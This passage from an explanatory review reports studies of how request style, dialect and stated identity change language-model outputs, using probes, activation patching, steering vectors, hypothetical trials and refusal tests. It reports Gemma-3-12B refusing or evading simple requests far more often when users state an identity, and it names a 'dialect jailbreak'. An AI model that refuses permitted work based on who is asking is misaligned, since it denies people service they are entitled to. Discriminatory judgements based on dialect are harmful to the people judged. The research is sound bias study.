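### Probes, patching and steering

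The next experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose internals are public. Van Koevering and Field trained probes on the activations at each layer to identify a request's style and the gender of its sign-off name. The best probes for both were at layer 5, where they identified style correctly 98.8% of the time and name gender 71.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The high figure for style is unsurprising, since a program could also separate most of the requests by counting words such as "maybe". It is more surprising that the probes did no better than chance at layer 0. Each word is represented there only by its embedding, but an average of the embeddings should already reveal such words.

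The probes do not show that the model uses style as a proxy for gender, though the paper suggests it may. Two kinds of information can be easiest to read at the same layer and still lie in different directions, and the researchers themselves think that style and name gender are largely separate at that layer. A stronger test would check whether a probe trained on names classifies requests in the women's style as female.

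Since a probe cannot show whether a model uses what it encodes, the researchers also tried activation patching, the technique with which Sun and colleagues had tested whether a model read "black" as a colour. They ran a request in the women's style, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the men's version, and compared the probabilities of the next token before and after:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

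*P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities, and the result is 0 if they are identical. Over 1,034 pairs of requests, the average was highest at layer 0 (6.57), stayed nearly as high through layer 7, and was 5.44 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of style.

The differences between layers are small compared with the variation between requests, which had a standard deviation of about 3.5. The values are also very large. If the logarithms are natural, 6.57 means that patching typically changed a token's probability by a factor of about 700. The two versions have different words in different positions, so patching may simply have disrupted the text. Patching in another rewrite in the same style would show how much of the change came from disruption. The experiment did not measure whether patching made the finished letters more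 formal.

The last experiment tried to control the style directly. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the men's style from the average for the women's style at layer 5, scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *v*, and added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength. Positive values of *α* steer the model toward the women's style and negative values toward the men's.

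| *α* | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| −30 | "I", "We" and "Our" repeated, with no coherent text |
| −15 | Place names and formatting errors with many brackets |
| 0 | An ordinary letter |
| +15 | Hesitant text with many hedges |
| +30 | "you" repeated, or fragments such as "of of of" |

Steering worked recognisably only at +15, where it made the model sound more like the women's style. A remedy would require steering toward the men's style, but this damaged the text at both strengths tested. Van Koevering and Field explain that the direction is entangled with other features needed for coherent writing. The strength may also have been a problem, since they tested nothing between 0 and 15 in either direction. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used for résumés, moves each activation only as far as a midpoint, whereas steering adds the same amount to every activation.

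### Dialect and stated identity

In these experiments the models wrote documents but made no decisions about the users. The closest evidence on such decisions concerns race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 versions of five language models tweets in African American English and in standard English. Some tweets formed pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The models then had to continue a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be". For the matched pairs, an adjective's association with the dialect is the average of

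log [p(adjective | dialect version) / p(adjective | standard version)]

A positive value means the dialect made the adjective more likely. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured most were all positive, such as "brilliant". The adjectives the models associated most strongly with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy" and "aggressive".

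In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Training on human feedback had improved the models' stated views but not their reactions to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

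They also tested other dialects and texts with errors, and found that a general dislike of nonstandard English could not explain the results. The study of women's style lacks a comparable control, such as equally wordy and unusual rewrites with no link to gender. Abdullah and Orji (2026) illustrate the need for one in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. Ten newer models still associated African American English with negative words in judgements about housing, but the differences were only modestly larger than those produced by trivial information, such as whether someone liked red or blue.

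Explicit cues can have more effect than implicit ones. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked the model Gemma-3-12B to respond in one sentence to fragments of Wikipedia text. It failed to do so for 28.9% of prompts when the user claimed to be a Black man, but for only 5.4% when the instruction was in African American English. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safeguards.

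Stating an identity seems to explain most of the gap. With standard English and no stated identity, the refusal rate was 4.5%, so African American English did not lower it. An instruction in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, lowered it to 0.8%, but stating an identity had a much larger effect, raising it to 20.7% even for White men. Of these "refusals", 97.8% were requests for clarification or similar evasions. The other model tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. All the profiles were male and the dialect was synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how women's style would affect refusals.

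Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also found that an explicit cue had a stronger effect. When models rated tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, naming the dialect widened the gap in ratings. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about a named group without showing any dialect, whereas these models saw the dialect and its name together.

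### Real users

Evidence from real requests is less worrying than evidence from rewritten ones. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected programming conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedges and wrote "can you" more often, but both groups generally preferred indirect, personal questions. A classifier trained on these requests correctly identified the writer's gender in 62% of requests from a separate experiment. Always guessing "male" would have been right for 58% of them.

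The researchers then ran some of the requests through newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They found no difference in code quality between women's and men's requests, or between direct and indirect ones. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a small effect. In a separate test with artificial prompts, words such as "collaborative" and "efficient" stood in for gendered styles. The women's style led to longer code that was easier to maintain and worked just as often. Whether the style makes code longer or shorter therefore seems to depend on the task.

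These results limit how far the main finding applies. Van Koevering and Field used older models and style differences that linguists had documented mainly among English speakers. If most women hedge little or not at all, the average difference between the documents that women and men receive will be smaller than the difference between the two rewrites. Hedging a lot would affect a man in the same way as a woman.

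### Who bears the cost of a remedy

A user could have a program rewrite each request in a more direct style, or add an instruction asking for formal language. Either remedy uses more tokens, which some users pay for, and Van Koevering and Field object that this makes it more expensive to write in the style more common among women. A user would also have to know about the problem, but she sees only the letter she receives, not the one a more direct request would have produced.

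The model's provider could standardise every request automatically or edit the finished documents. That would spare users the work but could override the wishes of people who want a plain or friendly letter. Van Koevering and Field would prefer companies to train models to write for the document's audience, whatever the style of the request. GPT-4's steady level of politeness suggests this is possible, though they did not test such training.

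Kondapally and colleagues tried a related remedy for dialect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. This reduced bias for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared two side by side. The 427 pairs of requests could be used for similar training, but someone would first have to decide which letter in each pair was the better one to imitate.
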